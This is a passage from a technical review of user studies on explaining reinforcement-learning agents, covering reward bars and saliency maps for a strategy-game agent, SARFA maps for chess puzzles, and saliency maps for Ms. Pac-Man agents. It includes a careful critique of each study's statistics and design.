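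The marking scheme probably favoured people who saw the reward bars too. Forty-six people wrote that the agent tried to maximise its score, and 36 of them had seen the bars. This idea was worth 25 points, so it raised the average of the people who saw bars by about 10 points relative to everyone else. Their total advantage was only about 14 points, assuming that scores varied about as much in all groups as in the two whose variance the paper gives. The answer was true of the agent, but it was very close to what the chart had repeatedly shown them, which was an agent choosing the attack with the highest total.

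Saliency maps matched the marking scheme less well. The size and health maps could suggest that these properties mattered, but participants earned the points only for saying that the agent preferred larger and healthier targets, and the maps did not show the direction of the preference.

### Paranoia and recklessness

The most interesting answers concerned a flaw that nobody had planted. The agent expected heavy losses from harming its friends, even when it was attacking an enemy. Anderson and colleagues call this "paranoia" and trace it to the learning algorithm, SARSA. After each action, SARSA updates the estimate for each kind of reward:

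$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)Q_c(s,a)+\alpha\left(R_c(s,a)+\gamma Q_c(s',a')\right)$$

$R_c(s,a)$ is the reward the agent just received, and $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. The learning rate $\alpha$ was 0.1, so each experience moved the estimate a tenth of the way towards its target. The discount factor $\gamma$, which reduces the weight of later rewards, was 0.9.

During training, the agent sometimes attacked at random to explore, and some of those attacks hit its friends. SARSA learns from the next action the agent actually takes, including random ones, so these mistakes lowered the agent's value estimates. The researchers turned off the random attacks after training, but the estimates stayed the same. The agent's first decision fits this explanation. The attack earned 121 points immediately, but its estimated total value was only 31, which suggests that the estimate included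 later losses.

All eight participants who noticed the paranoia had seen reward bars. If the bars made no difference, the chance of all eight coming from that half of the sample would be about 0.3 per cent. The result also makes sense because the chart had a separate bar for damage to friendly forts, which was strongly negative even for attacks that did not target them. Still, the other 54 people who saw the bars did not mention the problem.

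The advantage of saliency maps was less certain. Fifteen participants noticed that the agent became reckless when it was close to death, and ten of them had seen saliency maps. One wrote that the agent would "throw itself to wherever it thinks it will deal the most damage". The health map may have drawn attention to the agent's condition. Anderson and colleagues present this as a strength of saliency maps, but the count is too weak to support that claim. Even if the maps had no effect, ten or more of the 15 would come from the saliency and combined groups about one time in eight.

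### Two decisions in detail

No group was clearly best at predicting the agent's decisions. Each group did best on some of the 14 decisions, and none improved over time. At decisions 2, 3, 5 and 13, at least three-quarters of the control group was right, so an explanation could add little. At decisions 10 and 12, no group did better than the 25 per cent expected from random guessing.

The combined group did worst at decisions 6, 9 and 11, and the control group did best at all three. Anderson and colleagues attribute this to too much information. At decision 6, the agent attacked the second quadrant. One control participant predicted this "because it is the lowest health of all of the enemy objects". A participant in the combined group reasoned that the agent's choice depended first on its own health, then on whether the target was a friend or an enemy, and that it attacked enemies with more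 health. That participant wrongly predicted the fourth quadrant.

The second answer does look like an attempt to use everything on the screen. If the participant inferred the order of priorities from the brightness of the maps, the inference was unfounded because of how the maps were scaled. However, according to the researchers' marking scheme, the agent generally prefers healthier enemies. The participant from the combined group had the right general rule but predicted wrongly because this decision was an exception to it. The control participant predicted correctly using a rule that is usually wrong. At another decision, the control participant expected the agent to attack an enemy tank, partly because its health was low, but the agent ignored the tank.

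At decision 10, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies. Everyone in the reward group predicted the wrong target, and one of them chose the big fort with the least health. The combined group did best, though no better than guessing. One member who predicted correctly thought the agent would choose a target that brought enough benefit while preserving its own tank's health.

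Anderson and colleagues concluded in 2019 that the reward group needed saliency maps to see the importance of the agent's own health, which they called "key in this situation". In 2020 they wrote only that it "might have been key". The caution is sensible, because their marking scheme deducts 15 points for the false claim that the agent preserves its tank as much as possible, and the successful participant's reasoning comes close to that claim. Whether someone predicts the agent's action correctly is weak evidence of whether they understand the agent.

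The advantage of reward bars is more convincing at the three decisions with enemy tanks. The agent ignored these tanks unless there was no other enemy to attack. At decision 4, 77 per cent of participants were wrong, many because they expected the agent to attack a tank that threatened a friendly city. At all three decisions, both groups with reward bars did better than both groups without them. None of the six kinds of reward covered damage to enemy tanks, so the bars showed little benefit from attacking one. A saliency map could show that a tank affected an estimate, but not that the agent had little to gain by destroying it.

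### How much the predictions can show

With 14 decisions and four groups, some striking patterns will appear by chance. A group no better or worse than the others would come last about three or four times, so the combined group's three last places are unremarkable. It is more surprising that the control group came first at the same three decisions. But if each order of the groups were equally likely, a given group would come first and another given group last at three or more of the same decisions about one time in ten. There are 12 such pairings, and the researchers chose this one after seeing the results.

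Scoring predictions as simply right or wrong also ignores how far off the wrong ones are. Koujalgi and colleagues, who include several of the original researchers, therefore gave partial credit in two ways. One counts how many places the predicted attack is below the top of the agent's ranking. The other subtracts the predicted attack's value from that of the top-ranked attack. At the first decision, this difference is 59 points for the second-best attack and 315 for the third-best, but right-or-wrong scoring treats the two mistakes as equal.

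Partial-credit scores did not differ significantly between the groups, whether Koujalgi and colleagues used ranks (p = 0.59) or values (p = 0.87). They also built a statistical model to predict the scores from the type of explanation and features of each decision, such as whether an enemy tank was present. They then removed the variables that contributed least to the predictions, starting with the type of explanation.

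This doesn't prove that the explanations had no effect. With about 31 people in each group, a comparison of two groups would often miss a difference smaller than 0.7 standard deviations. Combining results across decisions could also hide benefits at some and harm at others, as the original researchers argued. In 2021, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues summarized the experiment in *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, writing that reward bars had helped predictions more than saliency maps had, although the results were highly inconsistent. The experiment provides good evidence of the inconsistency but little evidence of an overall advantage for reward bars, which was clear at only a few decisions.

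### What participants used

Participants' written reasons suggest why the saliency maps made so little difference to their predictions. Anderson and colleagues counted how often participants mentioned the current state of the game, an earlier explanation, or what they expected the next explanation to show. One answer could include several of these.

| Average mentions over 14 decisions | Control | Saliency | Reward bars | Both |
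|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current state of the game | 11.6 | 11.2 | 9.1 | 10.4 |
| Earlier explanation | – | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Expected next explanation | – | 1.0 | 3.5 | 3.3 |

The saliency group justified its predictions much as the control group did, mostly by citing what they could see on the game map. People with reward bars were more likely to imagine the next chart, for example by reasoning that one target would bring the largest reward for damage. In the combined group, 91 per cent of these imagined explanations concerned only the bars.

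This difference is plausible because imagining a reward chart means comparing the gains and losses of each attack, which also leads to a prediction. With a saliency map, participants must guess which properties will be bright and then work out which target those properties favour. Yet people who imagined reward charts did not predict better overall. They could understand how the agent compares attacks and still guess the amounts wrongly.

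The counts may miss some use of saliency maps. One participant in the saliency group explained a prediction by saying that the target was a small enemy fort with relatively low health. Anderson and colleagues counted this as a reference to the game. But size and health each had a saliency map, and the participant could have learned from earlier maps to consider them. They acknowledge that they couldn't detect this kind of use.

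### Mental demand and lack of time

Participants also completed the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire that rates mental demand, time pressure and four other aspects of the work on 21-point scales. People who saw reward bars, alone or with saliency maps, reported more mental demand than those who saw only saliency maps, by about half a standard deviation (p = 0.007). The maps may have been easier to understand, but the low rating could also mean that people did not try hard to use them. The second explanation is plausible because the saliency and control groups gave similar reasons.

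Participants had 12 minutes for the first decision and eight for each of the others. The combined group ran out of time on 17 decisions (about 4 per cent), compared with ten (less than 1 per cent) for the other three groups together.

Anderson and colleagues first compared the combined group's time with the control group's time plus the extra time taken by each single-explanation group. The combined group took longer than this sum at every decision, which suggested that using two explanations together added time beyond what each required separately. But the combined group could view four rows of saliency maps, while the saliency group had only one. The 2020 paper therefore treats the sum as a minimum and adds estimates for people who studied two, three or four rows. The extra time may simply come from the extra maps and the additional question after each decision.

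The same problem affects the ratings of time pressure. The combined group felt more pressed than the sum of the separate effects would predict, and Anderson and colleagues report p = 0.015. Their test statistic gives that value only for a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give about 0.03. They also used a test for paired measurements, which is odd because the groups consisted of different people. The participants' complaints and the timeouts make it plausible that this group was overloaded, but the experiment can't separate the effect of combining two types of explanation from the effect of providing much more material.

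Adding explanations does not always make predictions worse, either. In a separate experiment with a board game and 86 participants, Koujalgi and colleagues gave people different combinations of three charts. One group with two charts did significantly worse on one of four predictions. The group that saw those two charts and a third did better on the same prediction, and its average was slightly better than the control group's. If the amount of information were the only problem, the third chart should have made the predictions worse.

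### Differences between the groups

Random assignment left more engineering students in the groups that saw reward bars (39 out of 62) than in the other two groups (24 out of 62). This could matter if engineers are better at working out how a system behaves. But engineering students scored hardly better on the descriptions overall (a correlation of 0.08), so the imbalance can't explain much of the advantage of reward bars.

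The tests also treated all 124 participants as independent, although they took part in 55 sessions of one to six people, and everyone in a session received the same explanation. If people in the same session had similar scores, for instance because of how someone answered a question during the tutorial, the p-values somewhat understate the uncertainty. This is probably a minor problem because the sessions were so small.

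The tutorial's comparison of saliency maps to the AI's "eyeballs" may have mattered more. Someone who took it literally might expect the agent to attack the brightest object, but an object can be bright because one of its properties makes attacking it less attractive. A more accurate introduction might have helped participants use the maps better, or discouraged them from using the maps at all. The experiment tested only the "eyeballs" introduction, so its results apply to saliency maps presented with a somewhat misleading explanation.

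### Why the researchers combined statistics with close reading

Anderson and colleagues argue that statistics alone would have missed much of what happened. The decisions differed so much that an explanation could help at one and hinder at another, leaving no overall effect. The researchers therefore looked at each decision separately and read the reasons people had given. This let them connect reward bars with the agent's indifference to enemy tanks, a pattern that an average across all 14 decisions would not show.

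Their argument is a good reason to collect written answers. But with about 1,700 predictions, researchers can find a quotation to illustrate almost any pattern, especially when they already know which group did well. The paper uses one participant's mistake at decision 10 to illustrate the limits of reward bars, and also presents the same participant as someone the bars helped to understand the tanks. Both examples may be sound, but they show how much the conclusion depends on which answer a researcher selects.

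The explanation for the tanks is specific enough to test with new participants. Researchers could add several threats to the game that earn the agent no reward when destroyed, and predict in advance that people who have seen reward bars will be better at recognising that the agent ignores these threats. They could make a similar prediction for saliency maps, using states in which the agent's own health changes its choice. No replication of the original experiment appears to have been published.

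In the team's later work, Dodge and colleagues suspected that people had struggled to form a coherent model of the agent because it had no explicit model of its game. They built a new agent that learned to predict future states and planned by searching through possible moves, and they showed participants its search tree. They then added a structured review, in which participants predicted what should happen, described what did happen and explained why. Among participants given the same explanations, those who used the review reported an average of 13.2 problems in the agent's reasoning, compared with 6.3 for those who did not. The review group's reports were also more accurate. The review might also help people use saliency maps, but those studies did not include any.

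*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) reports another experiment in which reward bars substantially helped people identify which rewards an agent valued most. The paper attributes this to the bars showing the agent's expected rewards directly, while a saliency map leaves people to infer why a feature matters. This helps with questions about an agent's preferences, but it would help less with the hint pixels in Breakout, where the question was which part of the screen each agent used.

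## Solving chess puzzles with saliency maps

Puri and colleagues asked chess players to find the best move in a puzzle, sometimes with a saliency map over the board, rather than to predict an agent's behaviour or describe its strategy. The maps highlighted the pieces that mattered to the move a strong chess program had chosen. Players solved more puzzles with one kind of map than with no map, and fewer with another.

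The program was Stockfish 10, which did not learn by reinforcement. It searches through possible continuations and scores the resulting positions with a heuristic formula. In *Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution (SARFA)*, a short introduction to the work, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2020) write that they had wanted to understand AlphaZero, which did learn chess by reinforcement. They could use Stockfish because their method needs only a score for each legal move, which either kind of program can supply. An appendix to the paper shows a few maps for a network trained by reinforcement learning, but the experiment with players is not evidence about such networks.

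### How SARFA scores a piece

SARFA removes one piece from the board, has the program score the moves again, and repeats this for every piece. Removing a piece usually leaves a legal chess position, which avoids the problem with blurred frames. SARFA leaves a piece in place if removing it would make the position illegal, so the kings never get a score.

In the paper's main example, Stockfish moves a white bishop to b6, where it attacks Black's rook and queen at once. A white knight guards b6. Without the knight, the move no longer works, while the other moves keep most of their value. Puri and colleagues call this effect on a particular move specificity. Their other requirement, relevance, rules out pieces such as a black pawn on c6. Removing that pawn makes moving the bishop to b4 more attractive, so the move to b6 looks worse by comparison. But the move to b6 is still as good as before,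 so SARFA should not highlight the pawn.

Write $Q(s,a)$ for the program's score for move $a$ in position $s$, $\hat a$ for the move it chose, and $s'$ for the position without the piece. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities $P$, counting only moves that are legal in both positions. Specificity is the drop in the chosen move's probability:

$$\Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

For relevance, SARFA leaves out the chosen move and rescales the probabilities of the others so that they add up to 1. Call these rescaled probabilities $R$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities differs from another, compares them before and after the removal:

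$$D = \sum_{a \neq \hat a} R(s',a)\,\ln\frac{R(s',a)}{R(s,a)}$$

$D$ is zero when the other moves keep their proportions and grows as they change. SARFA converts it to $K = 1/(1+D)$, which runs from 1 down towards 0, and takes the harmonic mean of $K$ and $\Delta p$, an average that stays low if either of them is low:

$$S = \frac{2K\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

Here is an invented position with three legal moves, of which the program chooses the first.

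| Position | Move probabilities | Blur method's score | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | | |
| Piece A removed | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 1.08 | 0.57 |
| Piece B removed | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Piece C removed | 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 | 3.10 | 0.46 |

Removing A lowers the chosen move's probability by 0.4. The probabilities of the other two moves stay in a ratio of three to one, so $D$ is 0, $K$ is 1, and the score is 0.8 divided by 1.4, or 0.57. Removing B changes only the probabilities of the moves that the program did not choose, so $\Delta p$ and the SARFA score are both zero.

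The third column applies the blur method's squared-change formula to the logarithms of the probabilities, used as logits. This ranks B above A because the formula weights changes in every move's logit equally. Subtracting the average change first, which would have fixed the problem with the score display in Breakout, doesn't change the order here, as A would score 1.07 and B would still score 1.21. Using the probabilities themselves gives the right order, with 0.13 for A and 0.04 for B. Puri and colleagues write the older formula in terms of the policy, which suggests that they used probabilities. If so, the fault was milder in their chess maps than in this table, though B still gets a positive score for affecting moves that the program didn't play.

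### Why a move works and why the program chose it

Piece C is like the pawn on c6. Removing it makes the third move much better and leaves the values of the other two unchanged. The chosen move's probability drops to 0.2, as it does when A is removed. SARFA still gives C 0.46, so with three moves the relevance term lowers its score only slightly. Chess positions often have 30 or more legal moves, so the effect can be stronger. A piece whose removal caused the same drop of 0.4 would score half as much as A if one alternative move went from 3 per cent of the probability shared among the alternatives to nearly all of it.

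Whether the map should dim C depends on what the reader wants to know. With C on the board the program plays the first move, and without C it would play the third, so a map that hides C leaves out one of the reasons for the program's choice. But the first move works equally well with or without C, so someone trying to understand the tactic can ignore C. SARFA tends to explain why a move is good, but a person who wanted to know why Stockfish preferred b6 to b4 would need to see the pawn.

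The probabilities are also somewhat artificial. Stockfish plays the move with the highest score, and the softmax only puts the scores on a common scale. The probabilities depend on the unit of the scores, which the formula doesn't fix. If two moves differ by the value of one pawn, the better move gets a probability of 0.73 when the scores are in pawns, but practically 1 when they are in hundredths of a pawn, as they often are in chess programs. The same program could therefore produce quite different maps of the same position.

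Puri and colleagues also acknowledge that SARFA, like the blur method, can't highlight an empty square, although an open line of squares often makes an attack possible. They add that it removes pieces one at a time and ignores how they depend on each other. If two knights guard the same square, removing either one doesn't harm the move, so both may look irrelevant even though the move would fail if both were gone.

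### The experiment with players

The first version of the paper, from December 2019, describes a study with 15 players and ten puzzles. The players had Elo ratings between 1600 and 2000, on a scale where a player rated 200 points above an opponent scores about 75% on average. These are solid club players, though the project's introduction calls them experts. The puzzles had an average difficulty of 1800, so they were neither too easy nor too hard for this group.

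Each puzzle appeared either without a map or with one of three kinds. One was SARFA. Another used the Greydanus formula, with removed pieces in place of the blur. The last used a method that Iyer and colleagues had published in 2018, which records how far the action value of the chosen move falls. The first version gives these results:

| | No map | SARFA | Greydanus | Iyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
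| Puzzles solved | 56.67% | 72.41% | 37.48% | 59.51% |
| Average time | 77.53 s | 52.95 s | 60.23 s | 59.75 s |

Players' solve rate was about 19 percentage points lower with the Greydanus maps than with no map. Puri and colleagues observed that these maps often confused people by highlighting several pieces that were irrelevant to the tactic. This is plausible because solving a tactical puzzle depends on noticing a few pieces among many, and a player who trusts a bad map starts by looking at the wrong pieces. Players with the Greydanus maps were also 17 seconds faster than players without a map, which fits this explanation, since they may have settled on a highlighted piece too early.

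The paper's table shows that SARFA cut solving time by 31 per cent compared with no map, but by only 11 or 12 per cent compared with the other two kinds of map. Most of the gain in speed therefore came from having any map, good or bad. The paper's introduction describes the 31 per cent as a saving over existing approaches.

The study grew to 40 players and 15 puzzles in the version published in 2020. Puri and colleagues again report that players solved puzzles more accurately and faster with SARFA than with the alternatives. They still describe the Iyer maps as marginally better than no map, but the table beside the text shows the reverse, and the difference in the first version was under three points. There is therefore no good evidence that the Iyer maps helped players.

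### Whether chance could explain the differences

In its summary of earlier research, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) says the study found a "significant difference" in accuracy and time, but Puri and colleagues report no significance test. They also don't say how they assigned maps to players, or how many attempts players made with each kind of map.

The percentages in the first version can't be simple shares of the attempts, either. Fifteen players and ten puzzles give at most 150 attempts, and no fraction with a denominator of 150 or less rounds to 37.48 per cent. Puri and colleagues probably calculated a percentage for each puzzle or player and then averaged them. If a few of those percentages were based on two or three attempts, they could have changed the average a lot.

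If the 150 attempts were independent and split evenly between the four conditions, the 95 per cent confidence interval for SARFA's advantage over no map would run roughly from −6 to 37 percentage points. The interval for the effect of the Greydanus maps, also compared with no map, would run from about −41 to 3 points. Only the 35-point gap between SARFA and the Greydanus maps would clearly exceed what chance produces. The first version therefore provides fair evidence that people solve puzzles better with good maps than with bad ones, but weaker evidence that they do better with good maps than with none.

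The larger study could have settled this. With 600 attempts, the same 16-point advantage over no map would have an interval from about 5 to 26 points. But attempts by the same player are not independent, nor are attempts at the same puzzle. A condition that happened to get easier puzzles or stronger players would score higher regardless of the map. Separate results for each player and puzzle would allow a proper analysis, but the paper gives only averages.

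The results also do not carry over directly to Atari. The chess maps that did worse used a formula from Greydanus and colleagues, but applied it to a search program and removed whole pieces from the board. In Breakout, maps made with the same formula and a blur had directed students to the hint pixels.

### A map of the answer

One of the paper's illustrations shows how much of a puzzle's solution a map can reveal. White's queen captures a pawn on h7 next to the black king, apparently wasting the queen. The king has to take the queen, and then a white rook gives checkmate on h5, because a white bishop guards g6, where the king could otherwise escape. The SARFA map highlights the queen, the rook and the bishop.

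Those are White's three pieces in the solution. A player who sees them highlighted has far fewer combinations to consider, even without knowing how Stockfish works. The map also marks the piece that has to move. The formula can't score that piece, because removing it makes the chosen move illegal, so the researchers presumably handled it by a separate rule. It is unclear whether the players' maps also highlighted it, which would be a large hint in a puzzle where the hard part is seeing the queen sacrifice.

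Every map explained Stockfish's chosen move, and every puzzle had one correct move. Stockfish is much stronger than these players and would normally find that move, so the map revealed part of the answer. *A Computer Game Decision Interpretation Method Based on Salient Features* (Feng and Li, 2023) describes SARFA's maps as giving players "valuable hint information". The relevance rule probably makes them better hints because it removes pieces that matter only because they make some other move worse, which are of little use to a player looking for the right move.

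Research on attention supports this reading. *Effect of visual attention on the outcome of a chess game* mapped people's attention as they worked on 15 chess puzzles and found that successful solvers tended to focus on the critical areas of the board. This is a correlation, and better players may both look in the right place and calculate better. Still, a saliency map that draws weaker players' attention to the same areas could plausibly save them some of the work.

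In their defence, Puri and colleagues say that interpreting agents can help people understand the problem the agent solves, and a chess player may care far more about the position than about Stockfish. A good hint is a fair result for that purpose. But it doesn't show that players understood Stockfish better, because they could have improved without forming any belief about the program except that it was right.

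The puzzles could not separate the two kinds of understanding, because the correct move and the program's move were the same. Positions in which the program makes a mistake would separate them. A player who understood the program would predict the mistake, while a player who used the map as a hint would either be misled by it or ignore it. This test would need a weaker program than Stockfish, probably one trained by reinforcement learning, which would also bring the experiment closer to its original aim.

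SARFA can also draw maps for moves that the program rejected. The paper does this for the top three moves in one position and gets a different map for each. Researchers could show players the map for the second-best move without saying which move it explains. If many players then chose that move, the maps would be working as hints. Another group could see pieces marked by a strong player who had not consulted a program. If that group did as well as the SARFA group, the benefit would not come from information about the agent.

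Testing people after the help is removed is also informative. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) taught players two tactics, forks and pins, by recommending moves during practice puzzles. Some players got no explanation, some got useful explanations, and some got placebic ones, which look like explanations but contain no useful information. The study then used a series of test positions to measure what the players had understood. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, so the study doesn't test saliency maps, but its design would suit them well. If practising with maps made players better at solving new puzzles without them, the players would have learned something about chess, though not necessarily about the program.

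### Pieces that experts marked

Puri and colleagues also directly compared the maps with what experts "actually pay attention to" (*Chess Saliency Dataset*, 2020). Three players rated above 2200, well above those in the experiment, marked the pieces that were important for the correct move in 100 puzzles. A piece counted as important if at least two players marked it.

The comparison used the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen important piece gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unimportant one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. SARFA reached 0.92, higher than the Greydanus and Iyer methods. It also did better than either half of its formula alone and than versions that combined the halves with an ordinary average, a geometric mean or a minimum. Choosing the best of several formulas on the same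 100 puzzles used to test it can slightly inflate its score, and it is unclear from the paper whether SARFA's formula was chosen before the test.

The paper also describes each method as scoring squares, and it is unclear whether the comparison included empty squares. On a board with 25 pieces, four of them important, a useless map that gave every piece the same score would have an AUC of 0.5 among the pieces. If the 39 empty squares were counted as unimportant, its AUC would be more than 0.8. If the comparison did include empty squares, the ranking of the methods might well stay the same, but an AUC of 0.92 would be much less impressive.

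Puri and colleagues also removed one piece from each position, chosen at random from those the experts had not marked, and computed the maps again. The AUC was still 0.92, and it was the same when they instead removed a piece that SARFA had rated unimportant. They take this as evidence that the maps are robust. It shows that average agreement with the experts didn't fall, but individual maps could have changed in ways that cancel out.

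High agreement means the maps are plausible to good players, not that they are faithful to the program. The experts never examined Stockfish, so their marks, like a ball marked by hand in Breakout, contain no information about how it works. If a program found the right move for a strange reason, a faithful map would score badly, even though it would be more useful than a plausible one to anyone deciding whether to trust the program.

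In chess, plausibility and faithfulness overlap. If a bishop guards the only escape square, removing it spoils the checkmate, and the scores of any program that searches well enough will change. Expert marks are therefore a fair guide to how any strong program's scores will respond, but for the same reason they reveal little about one specific program. Stockfish and a trained network that both find the checkmate should produce similar maps, even if they find it in very different ways. Distinguishing the two would require changes to the program itself, or automated scores like those that *Benchmarking perturbation-based saliency maps for explaining Atari agents* applies to Atari agents.

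### Board games since 2021

No one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with chess players. Much of the later work has been on the maps themselves. A thesis, *Explaining a chess agents moves using local interpretable model agnostic explanations*, dealt with the missing kings by moving a piece to another square when removing it would be illegal. On 102 puzzles, its method performed about as well as the best existing ones. *PVCFA*, software that measures pieces' importance along a planned line of moves, reuses the SARFA puzzles. *Evaluating Interpretability Methods for DNNs in Game-Playing Agents* compared several kinds of saliency map for a network that plays Breakthrough, a simpler board game, and concluded that some of them showed which pieces were important to the network.

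Feng and Li did recruit players, for mahjong and for Surakarta, a board game in which pieces capture by travelling around loops at the corners. Their mahjong program, which came second in a 2020 Chinese computer games championship, relied mainly on deep reinforcement learning, so this study comes closer than the chess experiment to testing explanations of such an agent. They used versions of specificity and relevance to list the salient pieces or tiles for each program, and added a rule that anything threatening the player is automatically salient.

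Feng and Li first asked players which features mattered to the program's decision and compared the answers with their method's lists. The lists matched in 9 of 10 Surakarta positions and 8 of 10 mahjong positions, while randomly chosen features never matched. This test again measures agreement with people, and the method's rule about threats makes agreement easier to reach. Players naturally name a piece that is about to capture one of theirs, and the method includes that piece without checking whether it affects the program.

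They then randomly divided the players into two groups, showed one group the salient features, and asked both to choose moves. A choice counted as valid if it matched the program's. The group that saw the features decided faster, and Feng and Li conclude that the features are useful. They don't report the number of players, a statistical test, or how often each group chose the program's move. The speed is hard to interpret without knowing how often the groups matched the program, because the chess players were also faster with the maps that made them solve fewer puzzles.

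## Judging Ms. Pac-Man agents with saliency maps

Participants in the Ms. Pac-Man studies had to judge the agent itself, and they could not reliably predict what it would do from their own sense of good play. The game seldom has a single correct move, and the standard networks that learned it from the screen scored below the average human player. In a chess puzzle, which has one correct move, a saliency map of a strong program's choice can serve as a hint.

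The player steers Pac-Man through a maze, eating pellets and avoiding ghosts. Eating one of the few power pills briefly turns the ghosts blue, and Pac-Man can then eat them. A pellet earns 10 points and a power pill 50, while ghosts eaten in a row earn 200, 400, 800 and 1600. An agent can therefore clear the maze patiently, hunt ghosts or just stay alive, and these strategies can look alike for several seconds.

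### Masking one object at a time

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, made maps of whole objects instead of patches of the screen. Their program finds objects by sliding small stored pictures, such as a picture of a ghost, across the frame and looking for close matches. It then paints over one object with the background colour and runs the network again. The object's saliency is the resulting change in the value of the action the agent chose:

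$$w = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a)$$

Here $s_o$ is the frame with the object painted out. Suppose the agent turns right, a move with a value of 20. If painting out a ghost raises the value to 26, the ghost scores −6. If painting out a pellet lowers it to 18, the pellet scores +2. The formula keeps the direction of the effect, unlike the squared changes in the blur method and the absolute changes in the strategy game. An object's shade on the map shows whether it makes the chosen move look better or worse.

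But like the white queen in the chess example, a ghost can get a large score without affecting which way Pac-Man turns.

Forty people at the University of Pittsburgh took part, watching the material on a projector and writing their answers on paper. In one task, they watched a five-second clip twice, then saw three frames of object saliency and judged whether the frames came from that clip. In half the trials they did, and in the rest they came from clips in which Pac-Man was in the same part of the maze but moved differently. Participants were right 61.0 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and improved from 56.5 per cent in the first ten trials to 65.5 per cent in the last ten. Iyer and colleagues report a p-value of 0.04 for this improvement, but this is probably a misprint, since their test statistic corresponds to about 0.004.

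They also treat the 40 participants as a single classifier, ranking the trials by how many people answered "match". A genuine match ranked above a false one 81 per cent of the time. This figure is for the group's pooled judgement, and one person with one map did much less well. The task also may not have required any understanding of saliency. The maps showed where the objects were, so someone could follow their positions from frame to frame and ignore the shading. A third set of frames, with every object in the same shade, would have shown how much the shading helped.

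The other task was to predict Pac-Man's next move. Participants watched a clip that stopped just before an important choice. Half then saw the last three frames as ordinary screenshots, and half saw them only as object saliency maps, which did not show the walls or make clear what each object was. The saliency group predicted 58.0 per cent of the moves correctly and the screenshot group 56.5 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −6 to 9 percentage points, so the result does not rule out a modest benefit or a modest harm.

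Equal scores are a fairly good result for the maps, since the people who saw them couldn't see the walls or identify the objects. But the experiment doesn't show what happens when people get a map with the picture, which is how people would normally use one.

Accuracy depended strongly on the clip shown, and the gap between the groups also varied across the ten trials (p = 0.005). The screenshot group did better on one trial (p = 0.027) and the saliency group on two (p = 0.007 and 0.025). None of these three differences would remain significant after correcting for ten tests, but the overall variation across trials is probably real.

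On one of the trials that favoured the maps, Pac-Man could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some pellets. Three-quarters of the screenshot group expected it to turn left, and all but one of their explanations mentioned the cherry. In the saliency group, 60 per cent correctly predicted that it would continue down, citing the dark objects below. Iyer and colleagues take this as a case where the map shows what influenced the agent and people's knowledge of the game misleads them. They may be right, but the map also made the cherry harder to recognise, which may partly explain why the saliency group did better. Showing both groups the screenshot, with the map laid over it for only one group, would distinguish these explanations.

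### Tracing a score back to the pixels

Huber, Weitz and colleagues ran the most thorough study of saliency maps and Ms. Pac-Man agents, *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (2020; journal version 2021). They examined whether saliency maps help people judge an agent from short videos, and whether the choice of video matters more.

Their maps used layer-wise relevance propagation. This method neither alters the picture nor takes a derivative. It starts with the action value of the chosen move and divides that number among the units in the layer before it, according to how much each unit contributed. It then divides each unit's share among the units before that one, and so on until every pixel has a share. In the version that Huber and colleagues started from, a unit $j$ receives

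$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{(a_j w_{jk})^+}{\sum_i (a_i w_{ik})^+}\,R_k$$

$R_k$ is the relevance of a unit $k$ in the next layer, $a_j$ is the output of unit $j$, and $w_{jk}$ is the weight of the connection between them. The plus sign means negative contributions count as zero. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 6 and its three inputs contribute 4, 2 and −3. The inputs then receive relevances of 4, 2 and 0. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixels' shares add up to the original action value.

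In Ms. Pac-Man, this rule highlighted nearly everything on the screen, so Huber and colleagues changed it for most of the layers that process the image. Under the new rule, the largest contributor receives everything, so the first input in the example would receive all 6. The resulting maps are much tidier and concentrate on the area around Pac-Man. But the new rule would also give the first input everything if the contributions were 4 and 3.9, so part of the tidiness comes from discarding influences that were almost as strong.

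In automated checks, the researchers found that the maps depended on what the network had learned but hardly differed between actions. A map may therefore show what the network was responding to without showing why it chose left over right.

### Choosing the clips

A person can't watch everything an agent does, so someone has to select what to show. An algorithm called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV selects moments when the choice of action matters most and leaves out moments that look too similar to ones it already has. For these agents, Huber and colleagues measured importance as the gap between the two highest action values:

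$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \operatorname*{second\ highest}_a Q(s,a)$$

If turning right is worth 50 and the next best move is worth 10, the importance is 40. In an empty corridor where the two best moves are worth 30 and 29, it is 1. For each agent, the program ranked the moments in a 10,000-step recording by importance and took the top five that were sufficiently different from one another. Each clip also included the ten steps before and after the chosen moment.

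The original algorithm compared the best action with the worst. The researchers changed this because the Atari game accepts nine actions, some of which overlap, and two of their three agents strongly avoided certain actions. An agent learns little about the value of an action it rarely tries, so the lowest value could be arbitrary.

The new measure can also miss important moments when two actions have the same effect, as "left" and "up-left" often do. If both are worth about 50 and turning towards a ghost is worth 10, the gap between the top two actions is close to zero, so the algorithm skips the moment even though a wrong turn would be much worse. The selected clips were therefore important by the agent's estimates, but not necessarily the most important ones.

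### Three agents and four kinds of video

Huber and colleagues trained three agents for five million steps each, with different rewards. The regular agent earned rewards for increasing the game score. The power pill agent earned rewards only for eating power pills. The fear-ghosts agent earned the usual rewards but lost 100 whenever a ghost caught it.

They recruited 134 people online and assigned each to one of four groups. Two groups saw clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and the other two saw clips from random points in the recordings. Within each pair, one group saw the plain video and the other saw it with the saliency map overlaid in green. In a 2022 summary of the journal version, Huber and colleagues count 133 participants, in groups of 33 or 34. They also rename the random clips "likelihood-based", because situations that occur often are more likely to appear in them.

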